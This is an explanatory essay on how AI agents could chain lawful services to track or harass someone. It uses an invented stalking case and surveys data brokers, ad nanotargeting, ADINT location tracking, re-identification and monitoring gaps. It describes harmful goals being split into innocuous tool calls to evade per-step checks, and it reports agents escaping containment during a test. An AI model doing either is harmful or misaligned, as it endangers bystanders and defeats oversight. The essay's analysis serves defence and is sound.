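# How AI agents could combine lawful commercial services to track or harass a person, and whether it can be detected

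## The problem and the basic terms

Commercial services supply a great deal of information about private individuals and several ways to reach them. People-search sites sell reports on named people to the public. Mapping services show where an address is, social networks display profiles, and advertising platforms show ads to a chosen audience for a small sum. Most customers mean no harm. An AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out tasks with little human input, can use several of these services in sequence. Together, these steps can locate a person and help someone frighten or harass them, even though no single step breaks a rule.

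In an invented case, Colin Varga gives an agent the name of Ruth Adler, a former colleague who stopped answering him two years ago, and asks it to find out where she is now and get her attention. The agent orders a report from a people-search site, which gives her current address, and looks up the address on a map. It finds her public profile, which has recent posts about a choir. It buys a small advertisement that she is likely to see, with wording that would mean something to her. Then it sends her a friendly-sounding message that asks about the choir and says her new street looks lovely.

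The people-search site sells one report, as it might to a landlord or a former classmate. The mapping service looks up an address, the social network displays a page that its owner left public, the advertising platform runs an inoffensive one-line ad, and the messaging service delivers one polite note. None of the five companies has any reason to know about the other four. A conscientious employee at any of them could review the transaction and let it pass.

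Adler moved without telling Varga, and now he knows her street and how she spends her evenings. She half suspects that an odd advertisement she saw last week was connected, but she cannot tell how he found her, what else he has, or whether he will come. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, lists typical effects of stalking on daily life in its guidance *Stalking or Harassment*: victims change their route to work, ask relatives to collect the children from school, add locks and alarms, or move home. It also warns prosecutors that a victim may not know the full extent of a suspect's conduct. Adler knows about the message but not about the report, the map query or the profile search.

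She is also not a user of the AI system, whereas much of the public discussion of AI and privacy is about what chatbot companies do with their own customers' conversations. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents by whose data is exposed and who sees it. When a model gathers scattered public facts, they class the person exposed as a bystander and the person who sees the data as a malicious user, with the model working as a search engine. A bystander has no account with the AI company, so she has no settings to change and no consent to withdraw.

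### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that passes its output to outside tools and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software a harness or scaffold. The agent runs in a loop. As *ToolSafe* (2026) describes it, after the user makes a request, the agent reasons about it and proposes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action, until the task is complete. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside service, such as a search, a purchase or a message, and Varga's agent makes five of them.

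The trajectory is the full ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results in one session. Developers use other words for much the same thing. Anthropic treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) writes it as a sequence,

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

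where each a is an action, each o is the observation that comes back, and T is the number of steps. In the Adler case T is 5. The notation makes one thing easy to see: the steps depend on each other. The address arrives in o₁ and goes out again in a₂. The choir arrives in o₃ and turns up in the message, a₅. Each company receives its own a and returns its own o, while the trajectory holds all ten entries in order.

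Even the trajectory leaves out the outcome of a run, which Anthropic distinguishes from the transcript and defines as the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Varga's agent could end its transcript by accurately reporting that it has delivered the message, but the outcome that matters is Adler's fear, which no database in the chain records.

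### Judging a step and judging a chain

Someone reviewing the agent's work can judge the five calls separately or together. Each call is acceptable on its own, but together they show a man finding the home of a woman who had broken off contact, and then letting her know that he has found it. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call this kind of privacy harm compositional, because a chain of steps produces it even though a reviewer would rightly accept each step alone. They compare it to gossip. Someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation is unremarkable, but the confidence still reaches someone who can use it to harm the person. They think the hard cases are those in which no single company holds all the pieces at any one time, which is true of Varga's five suppliers.

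*SafetyDrift* states the same idea formally. It uses safe(a_t | context_t) to mean that action a_t is safe given its immediate context. The problem arises when this is true for every t but the trace τ as a whole violates a safety property. For example, reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email may be a leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, uses "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses, and rates it as the outcome that per-step controls address least.

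A check on a single step can still take earlier steps into account. *ToolSafe* formalises a check that runs before every tool call and takes as input the proposed action, the user's original request, the history of earlier actions and observations, and a description of the tool where one is available. A safeguard can fail because it reads too little or because it gives its verdict too late. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of test sessions for agent monitors, argues that existing step-by-step evaluations treat each action in isolation and miss risk as it accumulates, while those that read the whole trajectory usually give their verdict after the session has ended, when nobody can intervene.

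It is hard to decide when a reviewer should intervene in the Adler case. After three calls, a reviewer who could see the session so far would know that the agent has a name, a home address, a map of the area and a public profile. A solicitor tracing an heir or a volunteer organising a school reunion could easily produce the same record. The advertisement is strange, but the message, which mentions her new street, is the first step that looks plainly wrong to anyone who knows that she had broken off contact. By then the agent only has to send it. Waiting for certainty would therefore mean acting after the harm is done, but stepping in at the map query would obstruct many solicitors.

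Criminal law has dealt with the difference between a single act and a series of acts for much longer than AI companies have. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to consider whether the victim's experience "in its entirety" amounts to stalking or harassment. English law requires a course of conduct on at least two occasions, but the incidents need not resemble each other, so an advertisement and a message could in principle count together. Courts are cautious where the incidents are few and far apart. A prosecutor with one odd advertisement and one friendly message might well decide there is not yet a case.

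### Who means harm

Varga's request leaves open what he wants and how much of it he tells the agent. Both affect the information available to any safeguard.

Varga might state his purpose openly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, gives an example in which the stated purpose changes how Claude should respond. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user simply asks, but it should withhold the information if he asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill his sister. It may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking. If Varga had written that he wanted Adler to feel afraid in her own home, the agent would have had a reason to stop before the first call.

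Varga is more likely to leave out his purpose or give a harmless reason. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how a user can split a harmful objective into requests and actions that are each plausible on their own, so that the intent becomes apparent only over the full sequence. This is usually called decomposition. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the user has to do the splitting. An agent plans its own steps, so Varga only has to leave out his purpose, and the agent will split the task into the five innocuous calls itself.

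Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are fine even if most senders do, because the answer would let them do so little damage. Anthropic says that thinking in policies may also help when a user splits a harmful task into pieces. A request for a named person's current address is a harder case that falls between these extremes. Most of the thousand senders probably have a decent reason for asking, but the few who do not can seriously harm someone who will never see the conversation.

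Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, builds its tasks around this possibility. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei Lin. One page shows that the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. Another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. The user's goal is legitimate and every page is truthful, but the danger is apparent only when the two pages are combined. Mei Lin, the person at risk, takes no part in the conversation.

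In a similar version of the Adler case, her cousin means well and asks an agent to invite old friends to a surprise party at Adler's new flat. The agent finds the address and the friends, then writes to all of them, including Varga. Nobody has hidden anything, so a search for bad intent would find nothing. The agent would have had to notice that Adler had moved without telling Varga and realise that the invitation would reveal her address to him. Anthropic says that behaviour no one asked for should generally meet a higher standard than behaviour under instruction. It compares this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's orders.

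An agent may also go well outside its task. In a July 2026 incident described by KC and colleagues, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an internal cybersecurity test and reached the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and retrieved a small amount of private information. No user had wanted this, so a user's motive can't help determine who is responsible. KC and colleagues argue that responsibility should then shift to whoever set the purposes and means of the activity, and should depend on what they could have foreseen.

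### Where the chain could be stopped

The model is the first place where the misuse can be stopped, because it can decline Varga's request or any of the five calls. A per-call refusal is based only on the current request or tool call, and it works best when the harm is visible there. The model must also withhold the call itself, since *Reassembling Distributed Risk* points out that a model may write a refusal in its reply and still issue the tool call. Anthropic says that Claude "is not the only safeguard against misuse" and can rely on separate protections from Anthropic and from the businesses that build products on it.

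Those protections include monitors, which are separate systems that read an agent's activity and flag or block what looks harmful. A trajectory-level monitor evaluates the session so far, not only the latest step, so it could consider the map query and the advertisement together. If the calls fall in different sessions or under different accounts, only a cross-account monitor, which combines evidence from several sessions or users, might connect them. These monitors all depend on a company that can see the activity, and someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer may have no AI company watching.

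The services could also act, especially the people-search site that sold the address. Such a site is a kind of data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American privacy organisation EPIC, writes that people-search sites often charge a few dollars or even cents for a search and rarely check buyers seriously. He wants chatbot companies to stop giving out home addresses and directions for finding them, but he blames the brokers for the trade itself. In the Adler case, only one of the five calls is an order to the site, but it supplies the address that the agent then uses in the map service. The seller might have stopped Varga at that point by asking who he was and why he wanted the address.

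The law can bind the sellers and the AI companies in advance or punish Varga afterwards. Privacy law, as KC and colleagues describe it, attaches separate duties to the collection, processing, use, storage and disclosure of personal data. A regulator who checks those stages one at a time may therefore find no problem with any of them, much as the employees of the five companies did. Stalking law covers the conduct as a whole, but it covers only Varga's conduct and applies only after at least two incidents that Adler could report.

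## What commercial data, advertising and mapping services supply

The social network and the mapping service showed Varga information anyone could view for free. The advertising platform sold him a way to reach Adler but told him little about her. Only the people-search site sold him a fact that she had tried to keep from him. Other companies hold far more sensitive data, including phone location records, but they sell most of it in bulk, or to businesses and governments. How much harm an agent can help a private person do depends partly on which of these products that person can buy.

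### People-search sites

A people-search customer types in a name, phone number or address and gets a report that typically contains current and past addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, links to social media accounts, and the names of relatives and "associates", who are often just former flatmates. Many sites show part of a profile free and charge for the rest. *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) reports prices as low as $0.95 a record, or $3.40 a search on a monthly plan.

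The sites take most of their material from government records such as voter rolls, property filings, marriage certificates and court documents. Customers pay them to gather those records and link them to a name. The results can be wrong because sites sometimes merge the records of relatives who have lived together, and a buyer may go to someone else's home as a result.

Many buyers have good reasons for using data brokers. Dodds reports in *How mainstream online tools are exposing Americans to organized crime*, published in The Independent, that according to the industry, businesses use brokers to verify customers and run background checks, and police use them to investigate crimes. Journalists use them to find sources, and The Independent itself pays for a service that searches public records.

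Commercial data services were already being misused this way in the 1990s. In October 1999, a man who had been stalking Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old American, shot her dead at her workplace and then killed himself. According to Sherman, he had paid a single broker $20 for her date of birth, $45 for her Social Security number, $30 for a search that returned her home address, and $109 for her place of work. The total was $204, excluding a failed search that the company refunded. He reportedly had her home address already, but he didn't know where she worked. The broker got that information because an employee phoned Boyer and lied about who was calling and why.

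Later cases seldom include a record of exactly what the stalker bought. Dodds interviewed an American woman, given the alias Julia, whose partner's former girlfriend threatened her family by phone, walked past her house and drove a nail into her car tyre. The stalker told her, "I found your info online." Julia then paid a small fee to search her own name and found her past addresses, her roommates and her closest friends. It is reasonable to infer that the stalker had seen something similar, although "online" covers many other sources. In 2020 a lawyer disguised as a delivery driver went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, where he killed her son and critically injured her husband. Salas said specifically that he had bought "a complete dossier" from data brokers, with details of where the family lived and how she travelled to work.

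In June 2025, a gunman in Minnesota killed state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband Mark, and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. Prosecutors charged Vance Boelter, who had left notebooks in his car that listed 11 people-search sites and the names and home addresses of many Minnesota officials. An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit, quoted by The Record, that Boelter's preparations included identifying websites where users can look up other people's home addresses and relatives.

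As Dodds points out, the FBI agent did not write in the affidavit that Boelter had opened any of the people-search sites, and The Minnesota Star Tribune also described this as unclear. Jeff Jockisch, a data-broker specialist at a security company, went further than the affidavit, telling The Record that the evidence that Boelter had used data brokers was "overwhelming". Politicians' addresses also appear in other public sources. The notebook is good evidence that its writer saw people-search sites as a way to find officials at home, but weaker evidence that any of the sites supplied an address.

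### Consumer data sold in bulk

People-search sites, which sell to the public, are one part of a larger data trade. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American advocacy group, counts at least 750 data brokers in the United States, and many of the largest sell only to businesses such as marketers, banks and debt collectors. Their data can include loyalty-card records, browsing histories and braking logs from internet-connected cars. Marketers usually describe a group, such as homeowners over 60 in one county, and receive a list of people who fit.

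Researchers at Duke University tested how easily such lists can be bought. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel* (Sherman, 2023) describes how they searched brokers' websites for data about soldiers and veterans and found products with titles such as "Military Families Mailing List". They then contacted 12 American brokers and bought data from three. They identified themselves as researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members' Data for Pennies, Study Finds*. They also bought data through a .asia web domain and had it delivered to a server in Singapore, The Record reported, which gave some sellers reason to question who was buying.

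The records cost between $0.12 and $0.32 a person. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Military Data* (Sherman, 2024) describes two of the purchases, each covering 5,000 service members. For $0.32 a person, or $1,600 in all, the team got names, addresses, emails and phone numbers of people in and around Washington. The second file was more revealing but cost only $0.12 a person, or $600 in all. It contained names, addresses and phone numbers, along with age, marital status, estimated home value, an interest in current affairs, and a yes-or-no field labelled "casino".

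The researchers did not pay the lower price of "as little as one cent per name" reported in Axios' *Study* (2023). Some brokers' advertising suggested that rate for much larger orders, as The Washington Times (2023) explained. Some of the files linked people's names to their net worth, health or religion. Brokers also offered location data from phone apps, which the researchers chose not to buy.

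This market is more useful to a foreign intelligence service than to Varga. To get one woman's address, he would have to buy thousands and hope hers was among them. The Duke team documented sales and few checks on buyers, but no injuries, and team member Hayley Barton told Bloomberg Law that the risk was difficult to quantify. Fraud is better documented. In 2020 and 2021, according to the US Justice Department, three brokers admitted knowingly supplying information on millions of vulnerable elderly people to swindlers, and two employees of one broker later went to prison.

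### Advertising aimed at one person

Advertisers buy access to an audience, normally without learning who is in it. They describe the people they want to reach, supply an ad and set a budget. The platform shows the ad to people who match the description and reports how many saw it and how many clicked. A local choir, for example, could fill a concert for very little money by advertising to women in their thirties in its city who like choral music.

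The arrangement is supposed to keep personal data on the platform's side. Researchers have tested what happens when the description fits only one person. In an early, friendly example from 2009, Dave Kerpen, who ran a marketing company, described his wife so closely in a Facebook campaign that the ad reached her. In it, he told her that he missed her and would soon be home from Texas.

Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, showed that such an ad could also give the advertiser information about the person it targeted. Facebook matched ads to people partly using details they had hidden from other users, so its reports to advertisers could reveal those details. She worked out a friend's hidden age for a few cents, and the sexual orientation of a woman who was not her Facebook friend. She told Facebook in July 2010, and within a week the company changed its system,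 which made the attack much harder, though she thought it was still possible in principle. In 2018, Faizullabhoy and Korolova found that an advertiser could still use Facebook's advertising tools to reach a specific individual.

Facebook assigns its users interests, such as Italian food, and lets advertisers target ads by them. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many of a person's interests an advertiser needs to know to reach that person and nobody else. The researchers had the interest lists of 2,390 people who had installed their browser extension, and they collected from Facebook the number of users who shared various combinations of those interests. They defined N_P as the number of interests that makes a user unique with probability P.

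Facebook reported no audience smaller than 20 when they collected the data, so they could not observe an audience of one directly. They fitted a curve to the larger audiences and extended it downwards. With N for the number of interests, and A and B for constants estimated from the data, the curve is

log(audience size) = B − A · log(N + 1).

The logarithm of one is zero, so the curve reaches a single person at N = 10^(B/A) − 1. By this estimate, either 22 random interests from a user's list or the four rarest would single that user out with 90% probability.

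The team tested this extrapolation in October and November 2020, when Facebook had about 2.8 billion monthly users. It ran 21 worldwide ad campaigns, seven aimed at each of three of the paper's authors. Each campaign specified between 5 and 22 interests. Nine campaigns reached only the intended author, including all six with 20 or more interests. All nine campaigns with fewer than ten interests failed. The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total. Nearly all of the €305.36 that the team spent went on ads that missed their target or also reached strangers.

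The test was easier than a stalker's task would have been, because the authors could copy the interests from their own accounts and an outsider cannot see another user's list. The sample of three people was also very small. Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, addressed the first problem by using only what LinkedIn members show on their profiles. They estimated that a member's location and 13 random professional skills had a 75% probability of being unique among about 970 million users. Three authors again served as targets, and every ad that used a location and at least 13 skills reached only its intended target.

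LinkedIn's guidelines required an audience of at least 300 people, but the company was not enforcing the rule effectively. The researchers reported the problem in April 2023, and LinkedIn closed the report without accepting it as a vulnerability. By November, the company had fixed the problem and the campaigns no longer ran.

An enforced minimum audience stops an advertiser from reaching one person exclusively, but it is less effective against the advertisement in the Adler case. In the Facebook experiment, two of the campaigns that counted as failures still reached the intended author, along with 151 and 200 other people. Those extra viewers would matter little to Varga, because the line would mean something only to Adler.

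All of this work is at least three years old, and the platforms have changed since, so the figures describe what an advertiser could do at the time. They come from demonstrations that researchers ran mostly on themselves. If a stalker has used the same methods, the victim would have seen an ordinary-looking ad and had little to report.

### From buying ads to following a phone

Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked in 2017 whether someone without a government's resources could use advertising to track a person's location. They called the practice ADINT, for advertising-based intelligence. They bought ads through one company that places them in phone apps, and tested them on ten phones set up for the study and ten belonging to volunteers. A buyer could restrict an ad to a specific phone within a small area. If the company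 reported that the ad had appeared, the buyer knew the phone was in that area, whether or not its owner noticed the ad.

The University of Washington reported an accuracy of about 8 metres. In one test, the researchers followed a person's morning commute and located the home, a coffee shop, a bus stop and the office. They got no locations from the bus ride or the walk, because the phone had to stay in one place for about four minutes before an ad appeared. Under the right conditions, they could learn within ten minutes that someone had arrived at a place they were watching, such as a hospital. They could also see which kinds of apps the person used, which may hint at religion, health or dating habits.

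Most of the budget of about $1,000 that headlines often quote was a deposit the advertising company required. The buyer first had to know the phone's advertising identifier, a code advertisers use to recognise a device, and the owner had to be using apps that carried the company's ads. Owners could disrupt the tracking by resetting the identifier often. The researchers urged advertising networks to reject campaigns aimed at only a few devices and to look for buying patterns that resemble surveillance.

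Much of what they worried about is now an established business, although its customers no longer need to place ads. When an app has space for an ad, an automated auction fills it in less than a second, and dozens or hundreds of companies receive data about the user so that they can bid. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, describes how surveillance companies obtain this data by joining the auctions or buying from brokers. The product it examined, Webloc, offers a constantly updated stream of records from up to 500 million devices, including up to three years of past movements. These figures come from product documents dated between 2021 and 2025, so they reflect what the seller offered and may not match what every customer receives.

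The customers that Citizen Lab identified are public bodies, including Hungary's domestic intelligence service and the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Joseph Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, obtained an internal document about US Customs and Border Protection and reported in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (2026) that the agency had used location data from the advertising industry to track phones. Cohen and Hongo (2026), in *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location*, argue that the industry built a surveillance system for its own purposes and that governments can now co-opt it.

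Brokers also get the data through software that advertising companies give to app developers, who install it to earn money from ads. The American digital-rights organisation EFF (2026) found that some of these packages automatically feed users' locations into systems that brokers draw on. A developer might therefore pass on location data without intending to sell it.

Phone makers have made location data harder to collect since 2017. Citizen Lab credits Apple's restrictions on tracking and, to a much lesser extent, Google's changes to Android. Collectors have turned to apps that need a location to work, such as weather, fitness and dating apps. The industry accepts that much of its location data is inaccurate. Citizen Lab replies that someone following one person can tolerate flaws in 90% of the data as long as that person's phone is in the set. That is a fair point about coverage, but inaccurate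 coordinates for that phone would still mislead the buyer.

Recent evidence indicates that advertising data can still reveal where a particular phone goes, and at a far larger scale than in 2017. This evidence concerns governments that buy licences from specialist companies, so it does not show whether a private person with $1,000 could repeat the Washington experiment today.

Companies usually collect this data to sell things. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) reports that mobile advertising spending in the United States passed $200 billion in 2024 and accounts for more than two-thirds of digital advertising spending. Knowing who is nearby is useful to a café, but the paper points out that an online shop selling basketball merchandise nationwide gains little from location data once it knows who likes the team.

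Location data has hurt people without any government involvement. In 2021 a Catholic news outlet used commercially available app data to link a senior American priest's phone to a gay dating app and to visits to gay bars, and he resigned. Medical visits are just as exposed. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission told one company to stop selling data it had collected from phones in hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, but finds little to stop other companies from doing the same.

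### Maps, street imagery and faces

A mapping service takes an address and returns its position, a route to it, an aerial view and, in many places, photographs taken from the street. Private users usually pay nothing, and businesses that build maps into their products pay a small fee per request. Delivery drivers use the pictures to find the right door, and wheelchair users can check an entrance for steps before they travel. The service does not show who lives at an address, so it normally helps a stalker only if he already has the victim's address.

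Street imagery can occasionally help a stalker who does not know the victim's address. In 2019 police in Tokyo arrested a man whom they accused of attacking a young pop singer near her home. He told them that he had identified the railway station she used by comparing the scenery in selfies she had published with a mapping company's street-level images, neither of which gave her address. He said he had then waited at the station and followed her.

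Face search works from a photograph alone, without the name, phone number or address that people search requires. The service compares the face with a large collection of images and returns those that seem to show the same person, often with links to the pages where they appeared. Sites open to the public typically charge tens of dollars a month for full results. People use them to find out whether someone has copied their pictures, or to check that a stranger on a dating site is real. Police and intelligence agencies have their own products. The company that sells Webloc also sells a tool for investigating social media accounts. A leaked proposal for a contract in El Salvador, which Citizen Lab examined, lists searching for people by their photographs among the tool's functions.

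Public face search was used for harassment as early as 2016, when members of a Russian internet forum used a face-search site to identify women who had appeared in pornography, then sent the material to their relatives and friends. The women had used stage names, but these did not protect them from a search by photograph. A face match can also be wrong, in which case the harassers target a stranger who looks similar.

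### Services connected to agents

An agent that operates a computer through its screen, like those Zhou and colleagues tested, can in principle use a company's search box and read the report it buys as a person would, without the company building anything special for it. Sherman warns that chatbots sometimes give out home addresses themselves, so the agent may not need to buy a report at all.

Many services also have an application programming interface, or API, which lets other programs send them requests without going through a web page. Businesses relied on APIs long before AI agents existed. *Unique on Facebook* used one to collect thousands of audience sizes, which would have been impractical by hand. A programmer still has to write code to use an API, but newer tool connectors remove most of that work. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard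 that lets an AI system discover what an outside service can do and call it directly.

Mapping and advertising companies have built connectors that let AI agents use their services. Google released one for its advertising platform in October 2025. The first version could read an account's campaigns and results but could not create or change an ad, so an agent would have needed another way to buy one. In December 2025 Google announced connectors that it would run itself, with Google Maps among the first. Companies that sell business contact details have also built connectors, mainly for sales teams that use agents to research potential customers.

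These products are meant for ordinary commercial work. The agent uses its user's accounts and money, so a connector does not by itself give the user access to a database they could not use before. Some brokers that sell only to businesses would still keep Varga out, by their own account. LexisNexis told Dodds it gives access only to verified organisations and monitors how they use the data, and Acxiom said its customers cannot look up specific individuals.

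Varga might, however, have a job that gives him an account with the services that data brokers reserve for businesses. Jessica Tunon, a financial consultant in Washington, moved several times during 13 years of stalking and believes her stalker kept finding her through data brokers. He worked as an estate agent, which Dodds thinks likely gave him access to these business services. An AI agent working for someone with such an account could use the same login.

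## Why harmless pieces can add up to harm

KC and colleagues call a privacy harm like Adler's compositional if it meets three conditions. First, each step must be lawful in itself. Second, removing or altering any one step would have kept the information from reaching the point where it did harm. Third, the end result must have a real effect on the person and must break either the norms of the setting the information came from or a legal rule that protects it.

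The main example is a cancer survivor, X, whose national law allows people to keep a past diagnosis from insurers. X switches on a chatbot's memory, tells the chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software has no access to the chatbot, but it rates X as a higher risk based on the form X submitted. The legal protection failed even though only X passed information from one company to the other.

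KC and colleagues contrast this compositional harm with cumulative risk. Two badly secured databases are worse than one, but an inspector looking at either one can find and fix the weakness. In the insurance case, an inspector at the chatbot company would check whether the stored memories are secure, and one at the insurer would check whether the software is accurate and unbiased. Both could do their jobs perfectly and X would still pay more. Stricter inspection of individual steps therefore reduces cumulative risk but may not prevent compositional harm.

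A lawyer might object that one of X's steps was unlawful. Perhaps the chatbot used the memory for a new purpose, or the insurer penalised indirect signs of a diagnosis that the law protects. KC and colleagues answer that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would discover the second breach. That answer is fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that nobody can see the fault by looking at one step. That claim is enough for the Adler case, where the final message may well form part of a criminal course of conduct.

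The second condition is harder to apply to her case. Varga needed her address to mention her street, but he did not need the map. Many people-search sites sell the same address, so if one had refused him, the agent could have used another. On a strict reading, then, no particular seller was necessary. The condition makes more sense for kinds of information than for individual suppliers.

### How a few facts single out one person

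Sometimes the searcher does not even start with a name. Suppose that someone in an invented city of 1,000,000 adults writes an anonymous post, and a reader gathers that she is a veterinary nurse, sings in a choir and lives in a certain district. One adult in 500 is a veterinary nurse, one in 50 sings in a choir and one in 40 lives in the district. Then

1,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1.

The first fact narrows the search for the woman to 2,000 people, adding the second narrows it to 40, and adding the third leaves only her. Any one of these facts alone would have left her among about 2,000 others or more.

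The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that veterinary nurses sing in choirs as often as everyone else and that nurses who sing are no more likely than other people to live in that district. If the city's animal hospital has a popular staff choir and one nurse in five sings, choir membership narrows the 2,000 nurses only to 400, and the district narrows those to ten. Facts that rarely occur together narrow the search more than the multiplication predicts, so a person who combines them is easier to identify.

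The figure of one is also an average. Even if the reader already knows that the writer fits all three descriptions, on average about one other adult will fit them too, and the chance that nobody else does is only about 37%. A fourth independent fact, shared by one adult in 20, raises that chance to about 95%.

Researchers often express the same result in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a fact that is true of a share s of the population provides log₂(1/s) bits. The three facts provide 8.97, 5.64 and 5.32 bits. They total 19.93 bits, which equals log₂(1,000,000) and is therefore enough to single out one person in a million. With the staff choir, singing provides only 2.32 bits, which leaves the reader 3.32 bits short, with ten candidates remaining. A larger population gives little extra protection. In a city twice the size, the reader would need only one more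 bit, and about 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion on Earth.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate how many people a few ordinary facts could single out. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, she estimated that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode) together singled out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

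Hayes (2014) shows why the first figure is so high. If 5,000 people of one sex in one ZIP code each had a random birth date from the past hundred years (36,500 possible dates), an average of 4,360 of them, again 87%, would share their date with nobody else in the group. Real populations are less even, though, and people in large age groups and crowded areas are harder to pick out. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and found 63%. That is the better figure to quote, and it still covers most Americans.

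To put a name to a unique combination of details, someone has to match it to a list that includes names. Sweeney did this in 1997 with hospital records that Massachusetts had released without names. She bought the voter roll for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived, and found six voters with his date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. The roll left out residents who had not registered to vote, so this kind of match can be wrong.

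Varga knew Adler's name, so he needed this arithmetic only to tell her apart from other people named Ruth Adler. Combining sources can also reveal facts that appear in none of them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a source states outright, what its wording implies, and patterns that emerge only across several sources. Adler's choir posts and the choir's public calendar might together suggest which evenings her flat is empty, although she has never told anyone.

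### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to object to what Varga did, even if he used only information that was already public or on sale. As KC and colleagues summarise it, the theory holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from, not just on secrecy or personal control over information. A patient expects her doctor to pass her test results to a specialist, but would be appalled if he passed them to her employer.

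Chen and colleagues describe a flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information moves. Suppose Adler gave her new address to the local election office so that she could vote. She was the sender, the office was the recipient, and the condition was that the office would use the address to run elections. When a people-search site sells the address to Varga, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender is now a company Adler has never dealt with, the recipient is a man she was avoiding, and the condition is a small payment.

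The choir posts are a harder case because Adler left them open to everyone, including Varga. Chen and colleagues would say the breach lies in the purpose, since people publish such things for limited, harmless reasons and a stranger then uses them to build a profile. They analysed the reaction to one widely shared case in which AI search tools had gathered information about students, and found that many of the 2,159 comments expressed helplessness. They chose the case because it had drawn so much attention, so it illustrates the objection but does not show how common it is.

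Contextual integrity works best where people agree about the norms, as they do for medical records but much less for home addresses. Several American states publish parts of their voter rolls so that campaigns and journalists can check them, and a data broker could argue that decades of open trade have made selling addresses normal too. Nissenbaum argues that a custom is not right merely because it exists, and that a new flow of information must serve the purposes of the setting the information comes from. Selling voters' addresses to strangers does little for elections and may discourage some people from registering. But this objection rests on a judgement about what elections are for, and an AI agent has no agreed list of such judgements to consult.

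European data protection law requires companies to collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse it in incompatible ways. KC and colleagues think this rule captures only part of Nissenbaum's idea, because a purpose is narrower than her combination of people, information and conditions.

### Practical obscurity

Until recently, a person in Adler's position also had some protection because her new address was hard to find. Even if it was in a public file, somebody had to know which office held it, travel there and look. American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have because scattered public facts are hard to gather. The phrase comes from a 1989 case in which journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Courts and police stations around the country had made the individual entries public, but the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold its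 compiled version because a summary in one place threatens privacy in a way that the separate files do not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union used similar reasoning about search engines in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, had complained that a Google search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. The court observed that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of that person, connecting details that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. It held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links when the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or out of date, unless the public has a stronger interest in it, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The newspaper could keep its page online, so the court treated the assembled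 results as a separate intrusion from the publication of each piece.

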